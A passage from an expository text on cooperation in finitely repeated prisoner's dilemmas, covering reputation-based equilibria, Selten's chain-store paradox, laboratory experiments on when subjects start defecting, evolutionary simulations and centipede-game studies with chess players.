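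Salmi (2024) proved in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* that players can sustain cooperation even when their private deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end of the game is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Neyman had earlier studied cooperation without common knowledge of the number of rounds. Spohn's million rounds are therefore a problem for cooperation only if people share the limit in a very demanding sense, which requires more than each person believing in it separately.

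### When defection damages later rounds

A known end does less harm to cooperation if defecting today spoils tomorrow's game, whatever the partner decides. Teddy Seidenfeld suggested achieving this by making the game's continuation depend on past cooperation, which Spohn thought a sound but partial solution. Its effect depends on how much the players would lose if the game stopped.

Suppose that a ten-round dilemma stops as soon as anyone defects, and that missed rounds pay nothing. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, round 10 is worth only 1 point to each player, because both will defect there. If the other player cooperates in round 9, cooperating brings 3 + 1 = 4 points and defecting brings 5. The players therefore defect in round 9 and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round, as before.

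Adding 2 points to every payoff makes them 7, 5, 3 and 2. This would change nothing in the ordinary repeated dilemma, but here it makes round 10 worth 3 points. If the other player cooperates in round 9, cooperating then brings 8 points in total and defecting brings 7, so the players can cooperate for nine rounds and defect only in the tenth. This is possible whenever the payoff from mutual defection exceeds the gain from defecting alone. But if one player expects the other to defect and end the game anyway, defecting at once is still the best reply.

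*Cooperation in a modified version of the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma game* (Janssen, Gorter and van de Meerendonk, 1997) keeps the number of rounds fixed but lets defection reduce later payoffs. Its example is fishermen who share a stock of fish. If one takes too much, fishing is harder for everybody the next season, and the stock recovers only gradually. Each season is still a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the players did before.

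For instance, suppose that when one player defects, both lose 1.2 points in the next round, 0.6 in the round after and 0.3 in the third. When both defect, the losses start at 1.5 and also halve each round. The agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. In round 7 of ten, defecting would lose it 2.1 points over the remaining three rounds, so it cooperates. In round 8, defecting would lose it only 1.8 points, so it defects. The players can therefore cooperate in rounds 1 to 7 and defect in rounds 8 to 10, although both know from the start when the game will end.

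### How likely a tit-for-tat partner has to be

An agent that knows which round is last may still be unsure about its partner. Suppose *M* rounds remain and the partner will either play tit for tat or always defect. The agent considers two plans. The first is to always defect. The second is to cooperate until the partner defects or the last round begins, and to defect from then on.

Against tit for tat, the cooperative plan earns 3 points in every round but the last and 5 in the last, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, so the cooperative plan is ahead by 2*M* − 2 points. Against a constant defector, the cooperative plan earns 1 point less than constant defection in the first round and the same afterwards. If *t* is the probability that the partner plays tit for tat, the cooperative plan is better when *t* × (2*M* − 2) is more than 1 − *t*, which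 means *t* must be more than 1/(2*M* − 1).

| Rounds left | Tit for tat must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (never worthwhile) |
| 2 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 3 | 1/5, or 20% |
| 5 | 1/9, or 11% |
| 10 | 1/19, or 5.3% |
| 100 | 1/199, or 0.5% |

In a long game, a small chance that the partner rewards cooperation is enough to justify cooperating early, because the agent risks only 1 point to find out. Similarly, a small chance that a predictor bases its prediction on the record can justify one-boxing. But if the agent suspects that its partner cooperates unconditionally, that gives it no reason to cooperate, because it would get 5 points in every round by defecting against such a partner.

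These thresholds are a simplification. They assume that a partner who does not play tit for tat will defect at once, but such a partner can also reason, and may find it profitable to pose as a tit-for-tat player. In a three-round game between the agent and a partner who is either committed to tit for tat or an ordinary maximiser, the reasoning is as follows:

1. In round 3 the agent defects, and so does an ordinary partner.
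2. In round 2 an ordinary partner defects, since the agent is going to defect in round 3 anyway. If both cooperated in round 1 and the agent still thinks tit for tat at least one third likely, it cooperates in round 2.
3. In round 1 an ordinary partner can therefore gain by cooperating. If the agent cooperates too, the partner gets 3, then 5, then 1, which makes 9 points. By defecting at once it would give itself away and get 5, 1 and 1, which makes 7.
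4. The agent can now count on cooperation in round 1 from either kind of partner, and is tempted to exploit it. If it defects in round 1, it can cooperate in round 2 to win back a tit-for-tat partner. This is worth 6 + 4*t* points on average, against 4 + 7*t* for cooperating in both rounds.

The agent cooperates in round 1 only if *t* is at least two thirds, far above the 20% in the simplified table. When *t* is between one third and two thirds, it does better by defecting first and making amends afterwards. The partner's pretence makes early cooperation harder to justify in such a short game, but in a long one the agent has much more to gain from keeping the pretence going.

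### Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on long games

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson worked out what happens in long games when the agent thinks its partner is either an ordinary maximiser or, with a small probability, a player that can play only tit for tat. They looked for sequential equilibria, in which each player's plan is the best available at every point, given beliefs that the player updates by the rules of probability wherever possible.

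Their proof depends on how much an ordinary partner would lose by revealing itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a chance *q* that the partner plays tit for tat, the main steps are:

1. Once it is common knowledge that the partner is ordinary, the usual backward induction applies, and both players defect in all the remaining rounds.
2. An ordinary partner that defects straight after the agent has cooperated reveals itself. It gets at most 4 points more than mutual defection would pay in that round, and nothing extra later.
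3. The agent can always cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. If it has just cooperated and *n* rounds remain, this brings it on average at least 2*qn* − 1 points more than mutual defection would. The agent's equilibrium plan must do at least as well.
4. A partner that copies the agent's last move throughout ends up within 5 points of the agent's score. By imitating tit for tat, an ordinary partner can therefore secure nearly as much as the agent.
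5. When more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain, imitation is worth more to the partner than the most it could get by revealing itself. It therefore plays exactly as a tit-for-tat player would.

While this lasts, the agent learns nothing about which kind of partner it has, so its doubt stays at the initial level. If that level is 10%, an ordinary partner imitates tit for tat until 62 rounds remain. In some equilibria the agent may still defect before then, but the partner defects in return, and the agent loses points. With these payoffs, it provably defects fewer than 134 times in those earlier rounds. Including the partner's replies and the last 62 rounds, at most about 330 rounds contain a defection, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million.

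Kreps and colleagues get a stronger result by setting aside any equilibrium that another would improve on for one player without making the other worse off. In the equilibria that remain, all the defections come near the end:

| Initial chance that the partner plays tit for tat | Defection can occur only in the last |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 rounds |
| 10% | 63 rounds |
| 1% | 603 rounds |

These limits do not depend on the length of the game, so the share of rounds with defection shrinks as the game gets longer. But they place no restriction on a ten-round game, even if the partner has an even chance of playing tit for tat. They are also loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent were certain that its partner played tit for tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last nine rounds, although the agent would defect only in the last one.

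The agent can have reason to cooperate even when it knows that its partner is ordinary, provided the partner is not sure that the agent knows this. The partner then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the agent. The agent sees through this but plays along, because it too does better if the cooperation continues. Kreps and colleagues extend the example to further layers, in which each player keeps up a pretense that the other may already see through. Cooperating until near the end can be rational as long as it is not common knowledge that the partner is ordinary.

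Doubt about the partner's payoffs has a weaker effect. Some people may prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points, to exploiting a cooperator. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other has this preference, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. But each cooperates only because they expect the other to, and other equilibria have no lasting cooperation.

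If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both players defect throughout. Everyone knows that the player whose payoffs are certain will defect in the last round, and even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate with a defector. Both therefore defect in the last round, and backward induction proceeds from there as usual.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later showed that doubts about the other player can support equilibria with any level of cooperation. The predicted level of cooperation therefore depends on which unusual partner the players have in mind. Tit for tat is a natural candidate, but the theory does not explain why people should suspect each other of playing it in particular. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's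 Dilemma* tested the model in the laboratory.

### The chain store's reputation

Kreps and his colleagues developed their methods on Selten's chain-store paradox, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. In each of the 20 markets, if the competitor stays out, the chain gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, for 2 each, or fight, for 0 each.

If the chain follows backward induction, it shares every market and gets 40 points. Selten compared this with a policy of deterrence, in which the chain fights anyone who enters one of the first 17 markets and shares only in the last three. If the threat keeps all 17 competitors out, the chain gets 91 points. If it has to fight ten of them before the other seven stay out, it still gets 41.

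Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but found deterrence a more convincing way to run the chain. He explained the conflict by distinguishing three levels at which people make decisions. At the level of routine, they follow past experience. At the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold. At the level of reasoning, they analyse the situation explicitly. Backward induction belongs to the level of reasoning, and a person may reach a conclusion there without acting on it.

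The reputation solution keeps the chain fully rational but assumes that its competitors see a small chance that it enjoys fighting. A competitor gets 1 by staying out and 2 by entering an uncontested market, so it stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 50% likely. An ordinary chain gives up 2 points by fighting, and gains 3 for each later competitor that stays out as a result.

In the last market an ordinary chain never fights, so the competitor there stays out only if it is more than 50% sure that the chain likes fighting. In the market before it, an ordinary chain sometimes fights to improve its reputation. It cannot do this too often, because a fight that everybody expected would tell the last competitor nothing. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's suspicion to 50%. If the suspicion starts at 25%, the overall chance of a fight is then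 50%, which is enough to deter the competitor in the nineteenth market. The suspicion needed halves again with each earlier market:

| Markets left, including the present one | Suspicion needed to keep the competitor out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.0001%, or about one in a million |

If the suspicion is 1%, the first 14 competitors stay out, and the chain earns 70 points from those markets without fighting anyone. It can get at least 12 more from the last six by sharing whenever a competitor enters, so it finishes with at least 82 points instead of 40.

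## What people do when they know which round is the last

Backward induction predicts defection from round 1, whereas the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues allows cooperation until near the end of a long game. Economists have tested these predictions in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, students play the prisoner's dilemma for money, keeping the same partner for a fixed number of rounds that both know in advance, and then start a new game with a different partner. Researchers can then see whether people defect in the last round, whether they start defecting earlier as they gain experience, and whether defection eventually reaches round 1.

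In an influential 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker, subjects played 25 games of ten rounds each. Most pairs came to cooperate for several rounds until one player defected, after which both defected to the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report that 17.8% of play followed this pattern in the first five games and 95.6% in the last five. The round in which subjects planned to start defecting also moved earlier, from an average of 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th.

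This looks like gradual backward induction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Selten and Stoecker inferred some of the intentions from subjects' written comments, and could do so only for a group of subjects that changed from game to game. They also used a single set of payoffs and did not claim that defection would spread back to round 1.

### Defection in the last round

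Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five later experiments, with 340 subjects in all. The experiments were by Andreoni and Miller (1993), Cooper and three colleagues (1996), Dal Bó (2005), Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), and Friedman and Oprea (2012). The table compares the first and last games that subjects played under the same conditions. It leaves out Dal Bó's two-round games and includes only those of Friedman and Oprea's games with the largest and smallest gains from defecting.

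| Experiment | Subjects | Rounds | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, larger gain from defecting | 84 | 4 | 44% → 32% | 25% → 8% | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Dal Bó, smaller gain | 108 | 4 | 37% → 34% | 20% → 12% | 1.8 → 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea, largest gain | 30 | 8 | 43% → 67% | 23% → 3% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Friedman and Oprea, smallest gain | 30 | 8 | 50% → 87% | 30% → 23% | 3.1 → 6.1 |
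| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 74 | 10 | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 14 | 10 | 36% → 86% | 14% → 0% | 1.5 → 5.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 30 | 10 | 60% → 67% | 20% → 27% | 4.6 → 5.5 |

Most people defect in the last round, and in most of these experiments they defected more often with practice. The exception is the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, whose subjects played only two games and so had little chance to learn.

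People might stop cooperating in the last round because no reward can follow, or because they expect their partner to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these motives in an experiment with 180 subjects at Tilburg University. After each round there was a 60% chance of another. In the main version, which 30 pairs played, each person chose what to do if the current round was the last and what to do if it was not, and the computer applied the choice that fitted.

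One member of each pair moved first. The other chose a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so the second mover had no need to guess what the first would do. Mutual cooperation paid 22 points each and mutual defection 15 each, while a lone defector got 33 and a lone cooperator 10. Overall, people cooperated 48% of the time if another round was to follow, and 15% of the time if it was not. The second movers' plans were as follows:

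| Second mover's plan | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but only if another round will follow | 33% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Second movers therefore cooperated mostly to earn a later reward. Those who returned cooperation only when another round would follow accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative acts. A few people did cooperate for its own sake, but 6% of 30 second movers is equivalent to about two people. In two control groups, subjects learned before each choice whether the round was the last, and Reuben and Suetens found no significant difference in how often they cooperated.

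Like the driver in Parfit's desert, the first movers had to decide whether to help before they knew whether they would be repaid. In 42% of their choices, they cooperated if another round would follow and defected if it would not. Second movers returned cooperation in the last round only 21% of the time, so a first mover could expect about 12.5 points from cooperating in that round and 16 from defecting.

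Cooperation was 32.9 percentage points lower in last rounds than in other rounds. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 points of this difference, more than half, to first movers who withheld cooperation because they foresaw that the second mover would not return it. They attribute another 13.6 points to second movers who had been cooperating only for later rewards. The remaining 0.8 points came from second movers responding to the first movers' extra defections. Each pair played only one game, so the experiment cannot show how this foresight develops with practice.

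### Defecting in the round people guess to be the last

Some people may also try to exploit the last round when they can only guess which round it is. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students each play 24 games against a computer program. The students knew the program would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. They also knew the chance of another round, which stayed the same throughout each game but ranged from 10% to 70% across games.

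Like the record-reading predictor, the program responded only to past moves, so a student who knew which round was the last would have gained by defecting in it. Without that knowledge, no round was a better time to defect than any other. With the payoffs in this experiment, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if that chance was above 50% and to defect throughout if it was below.

The students cooperated more when another round was more likely. They cooperated in 9.5% of first rounds when the chance of another round was 10%, and in 76% when it was 70%. But cooperation fell as a game went on, which would not happen if they followed the best plan. Other things being equal, it was about 12 percentage points lower in round 3 than in round 1, and about 19 points lower in round 4.

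Duffy and colleagues suspect that some students were "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last. A student who guessed perfectly would have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for the best plan without such guesses. Cooperation declined more steeply among students who did well on a test of reflective thinking, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. But sniping is still an inference from the students' moves, and some students were clearly confused. About half the students cooperated at least once after defecting, although this could only lose them points because the program they played against kept defecting once a student had defected.

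### Does defection move earlier with experience?

In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, subjects defected earlier with practice. In the subsequent experiments with eight or ten rounds, the average first defection moved later with practice. Embrey and colleagues argue that the results differ because subjects learn two things at once, with opposite effects on the average round of first defection.

Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and defect from then on. Suppose a subject plans to start defecting in round 5 but carries out the plan correctly only 60% of the time. In some early games she will defect by mistake before round 5. Once she stops making mistakes, her first defection will come later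 on average, even though she has not become more willing to cooperate.

To study both kinds of learning, Embrey and colleagues ran an experiment with students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner, which gave them more practice than in any of the five earlier experiments. Players got 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In an easy version, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22; in a difficult version, they got 87 and 5, respectively. Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and each student played only one of the four combinations of version and length.

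In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The share also rose in every earlier experiment with games of at least four rounds, and from 52% to 79% across them. (In a short game there are fewer ways to depart from a threshold strategy, so more of the play fits one by chance.)

Once subjects had settled on these strategies, defection did move earlier. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by about one round for every ten games played. Cooperation stayed high for six rounds before dropping sharply in the first few games, but for only four or five rounds by the end of the experiment.

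Subjects defect earlier as they gain experience, probably because each tries to defect before her partner does. But experience can also lead a subject to defect later, because she may find that many partners keep cooperating longer than she had assumed. This is one reason the shift toward earlier defection is slow.

Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two discuss each move and recorded how they reasoned about when to defect. According to Embrey and colleagues, the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents but did not consider that the opponents might be planning the same. The teams defected earlier than individuals did, though some cooperation persisted. They seem to have followed the backward argument one step at a time, in response to recent games, instead of working back from the last round to the first.

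### How payoffs and length affect cooperation

In practice, cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs and the length of the game, though backward induction implies that neither should matter. Embrey and colleagues explain much of this effect by calculating how confident a subject must be in her partner before cooperation is worth trying.

Players compare defecting in every round with cooperating until the partner defects. In the ten-round dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperative plan earns 30 points against a partner who follows the same plan, while constant defection earns 14. Against a constant defector, the cooperative plan earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. A player who chooses the cooperative plan therefore stands to gain 16 points or lose 1, and the plans are equally good if the chance of a cooperative partner is 1 in 17, or about 6%. This break-even chance rises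 to 1 in 5 with four rounds and 100% with two.

The general formula uses the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as its unit. Let *g* be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector, and *H* the number of rounds. The chance needed is then:

- *l* ÷ (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*)

A longer game lowers this figure because both players can cooperate for more rounds, while a player who stops cooperating after the first betrayal can still be exploited only once. The table applies the formula to the new experiment and compares each student's first 15 games with the later ones.

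| Game | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 15% → 9% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 35% → 33% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 28% → 21% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 60% → 55% |

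Embrey and colleagues compared a difficult eight-round game with an easy four-round game, choosing the payoffs so that cooperating would require the same confidence in both. The difference in round 1 cooperation was not statistically significant in either half of the experiment. The eight-round game should have produced more cooperation if, as researchers had often supposed, people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. A player in that game needs seven layers of expectations about the other's rationality, compared with three in the four-round game.

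A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making cooperation more valuable. But with only three sessions of each game, the test could have missed a moderate effect of the extra steps, and the gap between 57% and 45% in the later games is consistent with such an effect.

### Does defection reach round 1?

In the difficult four-round game, only about one student in five still cooperated in round 1 in the later games. In the easy eight-round game, nearly 90% were cooperating in round 1 when the experiment ended, and that share had not begun to fall.

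To estimate what would happen with more practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate sessions of up to 1,000 games. In the model, a player has beliefs about which strategies partners use, updates those beliefs after each game, and tends to choose strategies that would do well against those partners. The player also makes mistakes, which may become rarer with practice.

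Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four games. In the easy eight-round game, it kept declining very slowly, and round 1 cooperation could stay above 80% even after long practice. By the thousandth game, cooperation had fallen to 20% in round 4 and 9% in round 5. Embrey and colleagues could not rule out that it would eventually level off above zero.

Most of the difference in speed comes from the payoffs. When simulated players from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Under the easy payoffs, a player who defects too late loses little and so has little reason to change. At the end of the experiment, the best plan was to start defecting in round 5 or 6, but many students started later and lost little by doing so. In the difficult eight-round game, constant defection was the best strategy from the beginning.

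In an online experiment by Mao and three colleagues (2017), 94 subjects played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, far more practice than a laboratory session allows. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary of the results, the first defection came earlier as subjects gained experience, but this shift had mostly stopped by the end of the first week. About 40% of the subjects never tried to defect before their partners did, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. Their restraint kept cooperation going for everyone else, so the first defection in this group stopped moving well short of round 1.

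### A simulated population in which cooperation returns

Unwinding can also reach round 1 and then reverse. Lindgren and Verendel simulated a large population whose members follow fixed strategies and do not reason. Strategies that score above average become more common, and random mutation keeps a few copies of every strategy in the population.

At first, everyone cooperates for all ten rounds. A strategy that defects only in round 10 scores higher and takes over. A strategy that defects from round 9 then replaces it, and so on until constant defection dominates. If the simulation includes only strategies of this kind, whether cooperation returns depends on the mutation rate. In one example, with a mutation rate of 1 in 256, cooperation returned in cycles because mutation supplied enough cooperative partners to make cooperating worthwhile again. With a rate of 1 in 4,096, it never returned.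 Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population dominated by constant defection is stable if mutations are rare enough.

They then added two more kinds of strategy. A "Follower" defects in round 1 but switches to cooperation if its partner cooperated in that round. A "Convincer" cooperates in the first two rounds even if its partner defects in the first. Both still start defecting in some later round. Followers resemble the partner in Pettit and Sugden's argument who responds to unexpected cooperation.

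In a population of defectors, nobody invites Followers to cooperate, so they score the same as everyone else and can gradually become common. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Convincer that cooperates until round 10 earns 8 points against a constant defector and 25 against a Follower that cooperates from round 2 until round 10. A constant defector earns 10 against either. Convincers therefore outscore constant defectors once Followers make up more than about 12% (2/17) of the population. Cooperation then spreads, and the unwinding starts again.

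For some payoffs, Lindgren and Verendel found that these cycles continued no matter how rare they made mutations, though the cooperative periods took up less and less of the time. Longer games produced cycles over a wider range of payoffs. In some cases, whether a population settled at defection or kept cycling depended on where it started. A simulated population can therefore leave constant defection even when that is the only equilibrium outcome, but this result depends on which strategies the simulation includes and does not show that human populations do the same.

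### Learning, or doubt about the partner?

A slow decline in cooperation has at least two possible explanations. People may not understand backward induction at first and learn through experience to defect earlier. Or they may understand it from the start but doubt that their partners will act on it, and then expect less cooperation as partners defect on them. Both explanations predict that people will cooperate early in a game, defect at the end, and gradually start defecting earlier as they play more games.

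Andreoni and Miller tested the second explanation by varying what subjects had reason to believe about their partners. In one version, subjects had a 50% chance of playing against a computer that used tit for tat. In another the chance was 0.1%, and in a third they always played against another person. Subjects cooperated most in the 50% version, as the reputation model predicts, and cooperation did not differ significantly between the other two. Doubt about the partner can therefore increase cooperation, but the experiment does not show that such doubt explains cooperation in ordinary experiments, where nobody suggests that the partner might be a computer.

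Other results fit the reputation model less well. Cox and colleagues (2015) had subjects move in turn and showed some first movers how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. Under the reputation model, this should have reduced cooperation by removing the doubt on which a reputation depends, but cooperation increased. In the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative players sped up the unwinding only a little. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that subjects learned more slowly when chance affected their payoffs, as one would expect if they were learning by trial and error. Learning and doubt may well interact, since much of what subjects learn is how their partners behave.

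Neither explanation settles what is rational. A subject who learns to defect in round 6 may be responding well to partners who defect in round 7. She would have done worse against the same partners by defecting from round 1, so her learning does not show that backward induction is correct. The success of cooperators does not refute it either, because the argument concerns players who are sure of each other's rationality, and the subjects in these experiments had no grounds to be sure.

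### Chess players and the centipede game

Rosenthal's centipede game ends as soon as someone stops, so players in experiments cannot switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. This removes one source of confusion, since they only have to learn when to stop.

People who know which round is the last rarely stop at once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) found that after ten games, fewer than 10% of subjects stopped at the first move, and in a longer version fewer than 2% did. Most subjects learned to stop earlier, but some never stopped in any game. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain much of this pattern by assuming that about 5% of people are altruists who always continue, and that others continue for a while in case they have met one.

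Chess players are a natural group to test because they have long practice in working backwards from a future position. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) reported that players with higher chess ratings were less likely to continue, and that every grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first opportunity. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) tried to reproduce the result, but none of their sixteen grandmasters stopped at the first move.

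The conflict is hard to interpret from the moves alone. A grandmaster who stops at once may have followed the whole backward argument, or may only expect the other player to stop at the next move. One who continues may have failed to reason backwards, or may have reasoned perfectly but think the other player is likely enough to continue to justify the risk.
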